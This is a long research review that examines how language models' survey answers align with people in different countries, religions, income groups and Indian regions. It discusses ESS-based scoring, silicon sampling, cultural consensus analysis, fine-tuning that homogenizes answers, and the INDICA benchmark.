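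A badly translated question would produce the same error in every wave, so the map's stability across waves doesn't answer this objection. GlobalOpinionQA is less exposed to the problem because it compares answers one question at a time instead of combining them into a scale. It still depends on people understanding each question the same way.

The short Schwartz questionnaire in the European Social Survey (ESS) gives 21 brief descriptions of a fictional person and asks respondents how much that person is like them. Wightman and colleagues cite Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008) and Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz (2011) as finding stronger cross-national validity and metric invariance for it. Metric invariance supports comparing, say, how religion relates to values in Poland and in Sweden, but it isn't enough on its own to rank the two countries by their averages.

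The ESS also had an easier task, because its countries are mostly European and resemble each other more than Finland resembles Jordan. Even there, Bilsky and colleagues concluded that Schwartz's model fits "somewhat less well in less developed societies". Strack and Dobewall examined this qualification with data from 33 countries. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) later tested a revised questionnaire across a much wider part of the world, with 53,472 people and 32 language versions. The questionnaire measured 15 of its 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups. Reliability, meaning consistent results within a group, is necessary for a fair comparison between groups but doesn't guarantee one.

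Researchers who compare smaller groups face the same difficulty. A question about the importance of God could mean different things to a Nigerian Muslim and a Nigerian Christian, or to a grandmother and her grandson. These researchers also need to test for invariance, and they have fewer respondents in each group.

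## Whether models fit some countries better or some social groups better

A language model's answers to survey questions are closer to some people's than to others', even when nobody tells it whose view to take. Researchers have mostly compared these differences by country. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that models match opinion in the United States, Canada and Chile better than in Myanmar and Egypt. But a country's rank could reflect its mix of social groups. If a model answers like a university graduate, countries with many graduates will look closer to it than countries with few, even if graduates everywhere agree.

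Wightman and colleagues tried to separate the two. They compared ten commercial model configurations, including versions of GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral, with 50,116 people in 30 countries from the eleventh round of the ESS. They also had up to 15 social variables for each person, such as religion, income, education, occupation and migration background.

### Scoring each person against a model

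Wightman and colleagues used 47 survey questions about values and opinions. Twenty-one come from the Schwartz questionnaire, and the rest cover subjects such as trust, climate change, gender equality, homosexuality and European unification. They put each question to every model 20 times, in English and without a persona prompt, and kept each model's most frequent answer. They dropped any question that a model refused all 20 times, which left 45.

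They then scored every respondent against every model, one question at a time:

score = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of answer options

If a person answers 2 on a six-point scale and the model answers 5, the score is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. Identical answers score 1. A person's alignment with the model is the average of these scores over all the questions, and a group's alignment is the average over its members.

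The standard study averages the answers of a country's people before comparing them with the model's, but this method doesn't. In the hypothetical country A, where half the people rate the importance of God 1 and half rate it 10, a model that answers 5 would score only 0.55. It would score 0.95 in country B, where everyone answers 5 or 6.

Average alignment over the whole sample ranged from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7. To compare groups, Wightman and colleagues measured how far each group's alignment was above or below each model's average, then averaged these differences over the ten models.

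### Gaps by country, religion and income

Country had the widest gap. The models fitted people in Scandinavia and central Europe best, and people in some Balkan and Baltic countries worst.

| Grouping | Closest to the models | Furthest from the models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Sweden | Bulgaria | 0.0896 |
| Religion | Protestants | Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians | about 0.051 |
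| Feeling about household income | Most comfortable | Least comfortable | 0.0385 |
| Gender | Women | Men | 0.0095 |

The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria amounts to about half a step per question on a six-point scale, and the gap between Protestants and Muslims is about a third of a step. Both gaps are modest, but they are averages over 45 questions, so they could be much larger on some questions.

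Alignment also rose with education, with a noticeable jump between master's and doctorate holders. It was lower for the unemployed and for people who had grown up with money problems. Migration background mattered less, with a gap of only 0.0068. People with a Western migration background were slightly above average, and people with a non-Western one were slightly below.

Taken together, the models fitted the youngest and oldest generations slightly worse than those in between. But the pattern differed from model to model, including whether a model fitted older or younger people better.

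These results only partly fit the idea that models are closest to the people who write their training text. The results for education fit it, and people who spend the most time online were closer to the models than average. But people who spend the least time online were also closer than average, and when Wightman and colleagues grouped respondents by type of area, the models fit people living on farms or in the countryside best.

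The choice of questions probably explains part of the religious gap. Several are about homosexuality and gender equality, and on these most of the models either give answers that support equal rights or refuse to answer. Religious conservatives would be further from the models on those questions even if they were no further away on the others.

The widest gap is between countries, but that doesn't show whether country or social group matters more. The best-fitted and worst-fitted of 30 countries tend to be further apart than two genders simply because there are more countries. The country and social group gaps also overlap. Many Bulgarians are Eastern Orthodox, for instance, so the same people lower both averages.

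### Giving every country the same social mix

Wightman and colleagues therefore estimated how well models would fit each country if all 30 had the same mix of religions, incomes, education levels and so on.

Suppose that in each of two countries, a model's alignment is 0.70 with graduates and 0.60 with everyone else. Country X is 60 percent graduates, so it averages 0.66, while country Y is 20 percent graduates and averages 0.62. If we give X's graduates less weight and Y's more, so that graduates count for 40 percent of each country, both average 0.64 and the gap disappears.

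Now suppose that people in Y score 0.04 lower at each level of education. The gap is 0.08 before reweighting and 0.04 after. The remaining 0.04 is the difference between people in X and people in Y with the same education.

Fifteen variables have too many combinations to balance by hand, so Wightman and colleagues used inverse propensity weighting. They trained a classifier to estimate, from a person's social traits, the probability that the person lives in their country, then weighted each person by one divided by that probability. Someone with a probability of 5 percent counts ten times as much as someone with a probability of 50 percent, because giving more weight to people who are unusual for their country makes the country resemble the whole sample. The classifier's top prediction was correct for 35 percent of people, far more than the 1 in 30 expected by chance, so the countries did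 differ socially.

Reweighting hardly changed the differences in fit between countries. The standard deviation of the national averages fell by 1 to 15 percent, depending on the model, and the change was not statistically significant for six of the ten models. The order of the countries also stayed broadly the same. A Swede therefore tends to be closer to these models than a Bulgarian with similar recorded traits.

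This test is weakest for religion. Weighting can make a country's few members of a religion count for more, but it can't add people who weren't in the sample. Countries still differed noticeably in religious denomination after reweighting, and religion was the social variable with the widest gap.

Extreme weights also made the results for some countries less reliable. Israel started about 0.02 below average. It moved to roughly average when Wightman and colleagues capped the weights, but stayed near its original position when they instead removed people with very low probabilities. Based on this test, social composition probably doesn't explain most of the national differences, but religion might explain more of them than the weighted results suggest.

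### How much of the fit each explains

They also tested how well country and social traits predict a person's alignment score. They fitted the predictions on nine tenths of the respondents and tested them on the remaining tenth, repeating this until every tenth had been used for testing.

Country alone explained 7.3 percent of the variance in alignment scores for Mistral Large, 27.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, and 15 to 22 percent for the other eight configurations. For every model, country explained about as much of the variance as all 15 social variables combined, or more.

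Predictions were best when they used both country and social traits, which together explained from 27.8 percent of the variance for DeepSeek V4 to 42.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. Country alone explained no more than about 22 percent for Opus 4.7, so the social traits must have added at least 20 points. This is good evidence against using either country or social groups alone.

Wightman and colleagues compared two ways of predicting fit. The simpler one adds up the effects of each trait, while the other also lets one trait's effect depend on another, so that education can matter more in Poland than in Portugal. The second method's predictions were only moderately better. Being a graduate or a Muslim therefore seems to affect fit in broadly the same way across Europe, which makes it easier to use social traits without building a separate model of every country.

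### Why the choice of questions changes the answer

When Wightman and colleagues used only the 21 Schwartz questions, country explained a much smaller share of the variance for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, and its share also fell relative to that of the social traits. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model for which country still explained far more of the variance than the social traits did.

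The Schwartz questions cover abstract priorities, such as loyalty to friends or looking after nature, and Fischer and Schwartz found that these priorities are similar in most countries. The full set adds questions about specific issues, such as whether same-sex couples should adopt. Wightman and colleagues suggest that these added questions partly capture a country's political climate and media, which everyone there shares to some extent.

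An average over 21 questions is also noisier than one over 45, which by itself would lower the variance explained. But noise should reduce the figures for country and social traits alike, so it can't easily explain why the figure for country fell relative to those for social traits.

A developer therefore has to decide what the model should match. Differences between countries are too large to ignore if the model should match opinions about public issues. If it should match basic values, comparing people by education, religion and income may be a better way to find groups that the model serves badly than comparing countries.

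### What an alignment score leaves out

These percentages are shares of the variation in alignment, not of the variation in human values, which defenders and critics of national culture have long debated. Suppose everyone in one country answers 1 on a five-point question, everyone in another answers 5, and the model answers 3. Country then explains all of the variance in people's answers but none of the variance in alignment, because everyone has the same alignment score, 0.6.

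Averaging each person's scores over 45 questions can instead inflate country's share, much as averaging over people did for towns and regions. So the 27.8 percent for Opus 4.6 doesn't contradict the much lower estimates for individual answers.

Models that tend to choose the middle of a scale pose another problem. On a five-point question, a model that always answers 3 scores at least 0.6 with everyone, whatever their views. The tendency is common. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 37 models as substitute survey respondents and found that they chose the midpoint more often than people did, and the ends of the scale less often. In a similar audit, *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), extreme answers made up 27 percent of human responses but 2.4 percent of GPT-5.4-mini's.

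The high overall scores of Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large may partly reflect this, because Wightman and colleagues identify both as prone to middle answers. Groups whose members often choose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" would also appear further from such models. To check for this effect, the researchers scored a hypothetical model that always chose the exact midpoint. They found that some of the gaps between groups could be due to answering style, but the hypothetical model didn't reproduce the main pattern.

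The differences between countries and between social groups are more trustworthy than the ranking of models, because they stayed stable when Wightman and colleagues resampled the 20 answers. Resampling did change the most common answer at least once for about a quarter of the model-question pairs, and DeepSeek V4's overall alignment could plausibly be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.65.

The prompts were all in English and didn't vary in wording. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) found that agreement with World Values Survey answers changed significantly depending on whether a model reasoned before answering and how the researchers sampled its output. The Bulgarian respondents answered in their own language, so a model might fit them better if it also received the questions in Bulgarian.

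The sample is almost entirely European, with Israel the only clear exception. The relative importance of country and social traits could differ elsewhere, and studies of people's own World Values Survey answers have had mixed results. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) found that answers differed more by country than by age, education, income or gender, but *DVMap* (2026) found that religion, income or occupation predicted values better than country did in some domains.

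### Asking the model to play each respondent

Wightman and colleagues measured whom models resemble by default. A developer may care more about whether a model can adapt once it knows something about the user. Wang (2026) tested this with the same round of the ESS in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*. Silicon sampling means using a language model to simulate survey respondents.

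Wang took 685 respondents from each of the 30 countries and turned 20 facts about each person into a short profile in English, with sentences such as "I live in Germany" and "I am female". Two small open-weight models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, answered 42 survey questions as that person. For each question, Wang averaged the simulated answers by country and measured how strongly these averages correlated with the real ones. A correlation of 1 would mean that the simulated averages rose and fell exactly in step with the real ones, and a negative correlation would mean that countries with higher real averages tended to have lower simulated ones.

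The table gives the median correlation across the questions for Qwen, the better of the two models, alongside a comparison that uses no language model.

| Information used | Median correlation with real national averages |
|---|---|
| Age and gender | −0.03 |
| Country | 0.52 |
| Age, gender and country | 0.52 |
| All 20 facts | 0.44 |
| Real averages of neighbouring countries, no model | 0.55 |

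The country's name accounted for nearly all of the effect. Adding education, employment and income to a short profile made the results worse, even for questions about income. Wang concludes that the name triggers a general assumption about the country, which further details about the person don't correct.

The experiment can't show whether that assumption reflects real knowledge of national opinion or a stereotype. Wang also labelled every respondent with the wrong country. The simulated averages then fit the real countries worse than when the country was left out, so the model was using the name. But they fit the wrongly named countries hardly any better than they fit the real ones. This suggests that the model doesn't simply apply a fixed national profile to each name, since we would then expect Germans labelled as Greeks to answer like Greeks.

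The simulated averages were also often too high or too low. Estimating a country's average from its neighbours gave an error of 5.6 percent of the scale on a typical question, compared with 18 percent for Qwen, and was more accurate on 41 of the 42 questions. Larger studies of silicon sampling would need to beat this simple alternative. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) likewise found that simulated averages differed from the real ones by about 0.4 standard deviations on 27 World Values Survey questions.

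### Right about the country, wrong about the person

Within each country, the simulated answers were almost unrelated to the real answers of the people they were supposed to represent, with a median correlation of at most 0.03 for either model. An ordinary regression using age, gender, education, income and left–right position reached 0.21, so these traits contained some information that the models did not use. When Wang ran one of the simulations twice, 95 percent of the variation it produced within countries was random.

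How well the model matched a country's averages did not indicate how well it represented individuals there. Qwen's averages over the 42 questions matched the real averages more closely for Switzerland (a correlation of 0.91) than for Israel (0.75). For individuals, it did better in Israel but very badly in both countries, with average correlations of 0.077 in Israel and 0.014 in Switzerland. The order reversed in this way for 232 of the 435 possible pairs of countries. A benchmark that ranks models or countries by national averages could therefore mislead developers about how well a model represents individual users.

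Part of the failure was unrelated to culture, because for 39 of the questions the prompt gave only a range such as "1-5" without explaining what the ends meant. On the survey's question about whether gay people should be free to live as they wish, 1 means "agree strongly". Qwen's national averages on that question correlated at −0.82 with the real ones, probably because the model treated a high number as agreement. Ten of the 11 questions with negative correlations had scales reversed in this way.

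Wang tested this explanation on 22 questions by labeling the ends of the scale in words. Naming the country then improved the results for 8 of 10 reversed questions, whereas before it had tended to worsen them, and Llama showed the same pattern. The clearer scale also raised Qwen's median correlation for individuals from 0.01 to 0.08, still far below the regression's. An unclear answer scale can thus look like a failure to understand a country, and studies that present their scales differently may disagree for that reason alone.

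Larger models might use personal details better than these two, and a person's actual values might help more than demographic traits, as Abels and colleagues found. But predicting individuals seems hard in other tests too. Models simulated individuals' answers with only 30 to 40 percent accuracy on *SocioBench* (2025), a benchmark with more than 480,000 respondent records from over 30 countries.

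The two ESS studies are compatible, even though social traits matter in one and seem almost useless in the other. Wightman and colleagues kept a model's answers fixed and found that richer and better educated people gave answers closer to them. Wang changed the person described in the prompt and found that the model's answers didn't move in the right direction. A model can therefore fit poorer Europeans badly even when the prompt says that they are poor. Wang's profiles didn't include religion, so the study can't show whether naming one would work better.

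## Whether a country has one set of shared answers

A benchmark that compares a model with a country's typical answers assumes that people there share a set of answers worth matching. Cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology, can test that assumption. It estimates whether a group shares one set of answers, what those answers are, and how closely each member follows them.

### Recovering a lost answer key

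Romney, Weller and Batchelder set out the theory in *Culture as Consensus* (1986). An ethnographer might ask villagers about medicinal plants without knowing the right answers or which villagers know them. People who know the subject will tend to agree with each other, while people who are guessing will not agree consistently with anyone. The ethnographer can therefore use agreement to infer who knows the subject. The University of Manchester's *cultural consensus analysis* page compares this to reconstructing a test's lost answer key from the answers of people who know the material. Romney and colleagues got good results from as few as four people on familiar subjects.

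Pothugunta and Lalor applied a version of the method to the World Values Survey. It has five steps:

1. Put the answers in a table, with a row for each respondent and a column for each question.
2. Correlate every pair of rows. The result is an agreement matrix, which records how similarly each two people answered across the questions.
3. Extract the matrix's first factor, the single pattern that accounts for as much of the agreement as possible. Each person gets a loading, which measures how strongly their answers follow that pattern.
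4. Drop the sign of each loading and divide by the 99th percentile of all the loadings. This gives a competence score between 0 and roughly 1.
5. Average the answers to each question, giving more weight to people with higher competence scores. The result is the consensus answer.

The share of the matrix's variance that the first factor explains indicates how strong the consensus is. In a large group where every pair of people correlates at 0.4, the first factor explains about 40 percent. This share is different from the share of variance that country explains.

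Suppose three people's answers correlate at 0.8 with each other, and a fourth person's answers correlate at 0.2 with each of theirs. The first factor explains 67 percent of the variance. The first three people get competence scores of 1, and the fourth gets 0.36. If the three answer 8 to a question and the fourth answers 2, the consensus answer, weighted by these scores, is 7.4, compared with a plain average of 6.5.

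"Competence" is a reasonable name when the questions are about plants, but it is misleading when they are about values. The fourth person may know the country as well as the other three do and disagree with them. On a values survey, a high score only means that someone's answers follow the majority pattern.

### What the method can mistake for agreement

Correlation ignores differences in the overall level of people's answers. If one person says that a few politicians and no journalists are corrupt, and another says that all politicians and most journalists are, their answers could still correlate perfectly. A strong consensus on corruption may therefore mean that people agree about who is most corrupt but not about how much corruption there is.

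A divided country is a more serious problem. If the two halves of the hypothetical country A, which is split evenly over God, also gave opposite answers to every other question, answers would correlate at +1 between people in the same half and at −1 between people in different halves. The first factor would then explain all of the variance. The formula drops the signs, so everyone would get a competence score of 1, and the consensus answer to every question would be 5.5, which nobody gave.

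Analysts can catch this by keeping the signs, since half of the loadings would be negative. The other usual check, whether the first factor is much larger than the second, wouldn't help because there is no second factor. Real populations are never so neatly opposed, so it is unclear how often this matters. Pothugunta and Lalor's tables don't include either check. The most direct evidence on whether a country has one set of answers would be how much variance the first factor explains among its people, but the tables only show how that figure differs between models and people.

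### Ten models answering for ten countries

Pothugunta and Lalor used 146 questions in 12 domains, such as religious values and perceptions of migration. They chose ten countries by ethnic fractionalization, the probability that two people picked at random from a country belong to different ethnic groups. They labelled five countries with scores from 0.011 to 0.168 "single-culture" (Japan, the Netherlands, Armenia, Greece and Germany) and five with scores from 0.491 to 0.657 "multi-culture" (the United States, Mexico, Malaysia, Colombia and Peru).

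Ten models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama and Qwen, answered each question as someone from each country. Each model did this with six wordings of the prompt, which gave 60 sets of answers per country.

When Pothugunta and Lalor analysed the models' answers together with the human answers, some models had higher average competence than people did, for example on corruption and religious values. A model that always gave the consensus answer would outscore almost everyone who lives in the country, so higher competence doesn't mean that a model understands the country better.

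They then analysed people and models separately and compared the results using two measures:

- **Consensus consistency** is the share of questions on which the models' consensus answer matches the human one, after rounding both to the nearest option.
- **The difference in variance explained** is the share that the first factor explains among the models, minus the share it explains among people. A positive number means that the models agree with each other more than people do.

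Three domains illustrate the kinds of failure they describe.

| Domain | Country group | Consensus consistency | Difference in variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Single-culture | 0.88 | +0.121 |
| Corruption | Multi-culture | 0.80 | +0.228 |
| Happiness | Single-culture | 0.36 | −0.305 |
| Happiness | Multi-culture | 0.44 | −0.031 |
| Science | Single-culture | 0.48 | +0.150 |
| Science | Multi-culture | 0.36 | +0.202 |

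On corruption, the models mostly gave the right answers but agreed on them too strongly, which Pothugunta and Lalor call "consensus inflation". On happiness, the models agreed with each other less than people did (a "consensus gap"). On science, they agreed more than people did, but often on answers that people didn't share (a "heterogeneity gap").

Excess agreement was the most common pattern. Across the 12 domains and two country groups, the difference was positive in 18 of 24 cases.

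The consistency scores are harder to compare. Pothugunta and Lalor list five questions for each of these three domains. If they used only those, a score of 0.88 means that 22 of 25 answers matched across five countries. The corruption questions have four options and the science questions have ten, so rounded answers are much more likely to match on corruption.

### How far the conclusions hold

The "happiness" questions ask how often the respondent's family has gone without food, medicine, cash income or shelter, or felt unsafe from crime at home. These are facts about a household, and people who share a culture have no reason to give the same answers. People in Japan and the Netherlands probably agree because few of them go hungry. The models are still wrong when they fail to match that agreement, but the error seems to be about living standards rather than culture.

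Happiness is also the only domain in which the two country groups clearly differ. Pothugunta and Lalor ran 24 tests, one for each measure in each domain, and six had p-values below 0.05. With this many tests, one or two will usually fall below 0.05 by chance, so they applied a correction to the 12 tests for each measure. Only the difference in variance explained on happiness stayed below 0.05 after correction, at 0.036. Political regimes and security came next at 0.093, and no difference in consistency got below 0.132. Each group has only five countries, so the tests could easily have missed real differences. But the results don't support a general claim that models treat single-culture and multi-culture countries differently.

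The labels rest on the assumption that ethnic diversity means cultural diversity. Desmet and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two, and Germany, which is labeled "single-culture" here, has fairly varied values. The fractionalization scores also date from around 2000, while the survey answers come from 2017 to 2022. The groups also differ by region, since four of the five multi-culture countries are in the Americas and none of the single-culture ones are.

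Consensus theory requires people to answer independently, but the 60 sets of answers come from ten models under six prompts, and five of the models belong to the Qwen family. Six answers from one model aren't independent either, so the sets can't be treated as answers from a population. Most prompts also ask how "someone" from the country would answer, which invites a typical answer. Agreement among the sets therefore shows how similar the models' pictures of a country are, not how much variety a single model would produce if it answered as many different Peruvians.

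The happiness gap may also partly reflect weak models. The smallest ones, Qwen 7B and Phi-3, often had the lowest agreement, especially on happiness, political regimes and ethical values.

### Fine-tuning that makes countries alike

Two studies from September 2026 asked models to answer in the roles of many different people, which makes lost variety easier to see. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) examined the effects of training a model to match survey answers. They gave six open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters persona prompts based on 80 World Values Survey respondents in each of 14 countries. Each prompt stated the person's country, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status. The models answered 31 questions before and after fine-tuning (extra training) on the answers of 20 respondents per country.

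The alignment score, from 0 to 100, measures how close the model's answers are to those of the real respondents, with partial credit for near misses. The diversity score uses the same scale to measure how much the answers differ between personas from different countries, so it doesn't directly measure variation within a country.

Fine-tuning raised every model's alignment by between 1.7 and 11.9 points and sharply reduced the diversity of its answers. The table shows the results of training on all 14 countries and the average number of different options each model used per question.

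| Model | Diversity before | Diversity after | Options used before | Options used after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 2.48 | 1.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 2.06 | 1.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 2.31 | 1.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 2.64 | 1.19 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 2.66 | 1.06 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 2.39 | 1.42 |
| People | 37.9 | 37.9 | 3.61 | 3.61 |

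The last column does reflect how much answers vary within countries. If a model uses barely more than one option per question, it must be giving nearly the same answers to all Nigerians, and to New Zealanders as well. Its alignment score is higher than before, yet it hardly distinguishes between people.

A model that gives every persona the same answer doesn't always give the most popular one. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8 percent of the human respondents said "somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "not very much" for every persona. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models defaulted to an option close to most people's answers. That doesn't quite explain the result, because always answering "somewhat" would have scored about 0.80 on their measure, compared with about 0.74 for "not very much".

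They also warn that fine-tuning harms groups that models already serve badly, and give the worst-matched group of Nigerians as an example. Qwen 2.5's alignment with that group fell from 51.5 to 37.6. However, three of the six models matched their worst-matched group of Nigerians better after training on all 14 countries. The match got worse for all six only when the training data left out the United States and Australia.

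Much of the collapse could be due to Zhang and colleagues setting the temperature to zero, which made each model always give its most probable answer. A model that learned that 54 percent of people say "somewhat", and assigned that answer a probability of 54 percent, would still give it every time. The temperature was also zero before fine-tuning, so training did change something, but some of the earlier variety may have had little to do with how people differ. Comparing the models' answer probabilities before and after training would help settle this.

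The trade-off also doesn't seem to hold in general. *Beyond Alignment* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a related study by some of the same researchers, prompted 18 models to answer as people from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand, without any fine-tuning. Alignment and diversity were almost uncorrelated across the models (−0.12, 95 percent confidence interval −0.56 to 0.37). Grok 3 matched the countries well but gave similar answers for each, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave more varied answers that matched less well.

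Every model in that study was less diverse than the human benchmark, which scored 44.1, while the best model scored 36.1. But the benchmark uses only the most common answer to each question in each country, so two countries that are both almost evenly split can look like opposites.

### Profiles that pull people towards their group

In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined whether models lose differences between individuals. They sampled 1,000 World Values Survey respondents and 55 questions, and tested seven models, including GPT-5.1. Each model answered the questions once without information about the user, and again with a profile giving a respondent's age, education, occupation, continent, class and immigration status. The profiles named no country, so the study concerns social groups and continents more than nations.

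Alignment here is the correlation between the model's 55 answers and each person's own answers, averaged across people. Profiles raised it for five of the seven models. Llama 3.1 70B gained 0.27 from a baseline of 0.34, while GPT-5.1 rose only from 0.58 to 0.61. GPT-5.1's single set of answers for everyone therefore matched people nearly as well as its personalised answers. This fits Fischer and Schwartz's finding that people in most countries share many priorities. It may also be partly an artefact, because some questions have four options and others ten, and both people and models give bigger numbers on longer scales, which raises the correlation.

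Their main measure of lost individuality is the homogenization rate. For each group, such as people with the same level of education, they found the median human answer to every question. They then counted how often the model's answers for a person were closer to those medians than the person's real answers were. Replacing the model with another random member of the group gives a rate of about 50 percent.

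| Model | Change in alignment with a profile | Homogenization rate | Spread within groups, as a share of human spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.02 | 28% | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.27 | 55% | 0.75 |
| QwQ 32B | +0.21 | 67% | 1.04 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.05 | 69% | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.06 | 80% | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.03 | 81% | 0.55 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +0.06 | 83% | 0.57 |

Zhong and colleagues tested whether this depended on the groups by shuffling people's group labels 10,000 times. For the five models whose alignment improved, the real labels gave significantly higher rates than the shuffled ones on all six traits. They conclude that profiles improve average alignment by replacing individuals with group prototypes.

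Without a profile, every user gets the same prompt, and the researchers used each model's most common answers to it, so there was no spread between users. Adding a profile raised the spread from zero to about half the human level or more. For the five models that improved, alignment and spread went up together. Zhong and colleagues show that the spread remains too small in most models, but their data don't show that profiles reduced it.

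They also tried replacing the profile with a short conversation in which the user revealed the same traits while asking for advice about careers or investments. The homogenization rate fell for every model, to 32 percent for GPT-5.1, and they interpret this as a partial recovery of individuality. But in six of the seven models, the spread within groups shrank further. DeepSeek-V3's fell from 0.57 to 0.47 of the human level. Its answers moved away from the group medians without becoming more different from one another, and its alignment also fell. Only GPT-5.1's spread rose, from 0.55 to 0.69, but its alignment fell too.

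### Why good guesses vary less than people

Some loss of spread is unavoidable when a model makes its best guess about each person. If people's profiles account for 25 percent of the variance in their answers, a perfect forecaster who knows only those profiles will make guesses with half the standard deviation of the real answers, because standard deviation is the square root of variance. The guesses will also lie closer to the group's average than most people's answers do, so even this forecaster would have a high homogenization rate.

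Demographic traits usually explain much less than that. In Desmet and colleagues' data, age, sex, education and income explained 2.7 percent of the variation in answers to a typical question, so a perfect forecaster using only those traits would produce about a sixth of the human spread. Some of the variety in the models' answers is therefore probably noise, and a model whose answers varied as much as people's wouldn't necessarily represent anyone better.

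In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, Powdthavee (2026) used six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, to predict people's satisfaction with life on a scale from 1 to 10. The predictions were based on detailed profiles of 93,901 World Values Survey respondents from 66 countries and territories. Within income groups, people's actual answers had an average standard deviation of 2.17. The figure for the models' predictions ranged from 0.86 for GPT (60 percent too low) to 1.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash (24 percent too low). Two ordinary regression methods trained on the survey's life-satisfaction answers also produced too little spread.

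Life satisfaction varies more among poorer people than among richer ones, and all six models' predictions reproduced this pattern, even when Powdthavee controlled for differences between countries. The predictions were less reliable for individual countries. Excluding Iraq, an extreme outlier, the rank correlation across countries between the real and predicted strength of the pattern ranged from 0.54 to 0.80.

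A developer might therefore use a model to find groups whose members are likely to disagree, but would need survey data to measure how much they disagree. The prompt also asked how each person "would most likely answer", and Powdthavee collected only one prediction per person. Sampling several answers, or recording the probability of each option as Abels and colleagues did, would show how much variety the models can produce when not asked for a single best guess.

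## What changes when the unit is a region: India

India, with 28 states, eight union territories and 22 official languages, is difficult to treat as one culture. *Common to Whom?* (Madhusudan, More and colleagues, 2026) introduces INDICA, a benchmark for measuring how much everyday customs differ between Indian regions and whether language models' answers reflect those differences. Its questions cover practices, such as what people give new parents or how they greet a teacher, rather than values.

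### How INDICA decides what a region agrees on

Madhusudan and colleagues built the benchmark as follows.

1. They chose eight domains of everyday life with the help of the Outline of Cultural Materials, a catalogue that anthropologists use to classify cultural practices. The domains are interpersonal relations, education, clothing, food, communication, finance, festivals and rituals, and traffic and transport.
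2. They wrote sample questions, had GPT-4 produce more in the same style, and edited the results down to 611.
3. They recruited 25 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, with five each from North, South, East, West and Central India. Everyone had spent most of their life in their region, and everyone answered all 611 questions in their own words.
4. They counted a region as having an agreed answer if at least four of its five respondents said the same thing. GPT-4o made a first judgement, and two of the researchers checked every case.
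5. They dropped the 96 questions on which no region agreed. That left 515 questions and 1,630 regional answers.

Here are four of the questions. "None" means that fewer than four of the five respondents agreed.

| Question | North | South | East | West | Central |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common gift to new parents | Jewellery | Bangles | Clothes | Clothes | Jewellery and sweets |
| When shops most often give discounts | Diwali | Diwali and Pongal | Durga Puja | Diwali | Diwali |
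| How to signal without words that you are full | Pat stomach | None | Pat stomach | Pat stomach | None |
| Whether cars may have tinted windows | No | No | No | No | No |

Each of the five regions had its own agreed answer to 132 questions, and all five answers matched on 52 of them (39.4 percent). Agreement between regions varied widely by domain, with all five sharing an answer to about 12 of the 53 questions on traffic and transport but only two of the 109 on festivals and rituals.

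### Is Indian custom mostly regional?

Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that everyday cultural knowledge in India is "predominantly regional, not national". I think the data support a weaker claim, because requiring all five regions to agree is a demanding standard. If each region independently followed a common national practice on 83 percent of questions, all five would follow it on only 39 percent. Any two regions agreed much more often, from 60 percent of questions for South and East to 68 percent for North and Central.

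The result also depends on what counts as the same answer. The researchers counted "silk" in one region and "silk and cotton" in another as a disagreement, while GPT-4o was instructed to accept any overlap. In an appendix covering 106 questions with five regional answers, GPT-4o found that all the regions agreed on 71 percent, which the researchers reduced to 46 percent. Under the looser rule, most of these customs would therefore look national.

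Small samples can also make regions appear to differ when they don't. Suppose that in every region half the people give new parents clothes and the other half give jewellery. Five respondents would reach the four-of-five threshold three times in eight by chance. Two regions that both reached it would then "disagree" half the time, although their customs are identical. The paper doesn't report a test for this, such as sorting the 25 respondents into five random groups and measuring how often those groups agree. If they agreed about as often as the real regions, the regional labels would add no information.

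Still, some of the differences seem unlikely to be due to chance. When asked about games at the harvest festival, respondents in the South named jallikattu, in which people try to hold on to a bull, while those in Central India named kite flying.

### What models know when the region is named

Madhusudan and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. They asked each of the 1,630 questions 30 times, naming the region in the question ("In South India, what is the most common gift given to new parents?") and requesting an answer of one short sentence. They then used Gemini 3 Flash to compare the answers with the regional key.

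Most of each model's answers, 61 to 75 percent, were partly correct. Fully correct answers ranged from 13.4 percent for Gemini 3 Flash to 20.9 percent for Qwen3-VL, and 11 to 18 percent of answers were wrong. With half credit for partly correct answers, every model scored between 49 and 53 percent.

Answers marked "partly correct" mostly included material that wasn't in the key. The judge was told not to give full marks to any answer that went beyond the key, even if the extra information was true. Of the 100 partly correct answers from Claude that the researchers examined, 89 only added material, one only left something out, and ten did both. For example, according to the key, men in Central India wear rings every day. Qwen3-VL listed a chain, a wristwatch and sometimes a ring or a thread, and some of those men presumably do wear watches.

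The low scores are therefore weak evidence that models lack regional knowledge. They do show that models rarely give the one answer local respondents agreed on. The test also has no version that asks about "India" as a whole, so it can't show whether naming the region improved the answers.

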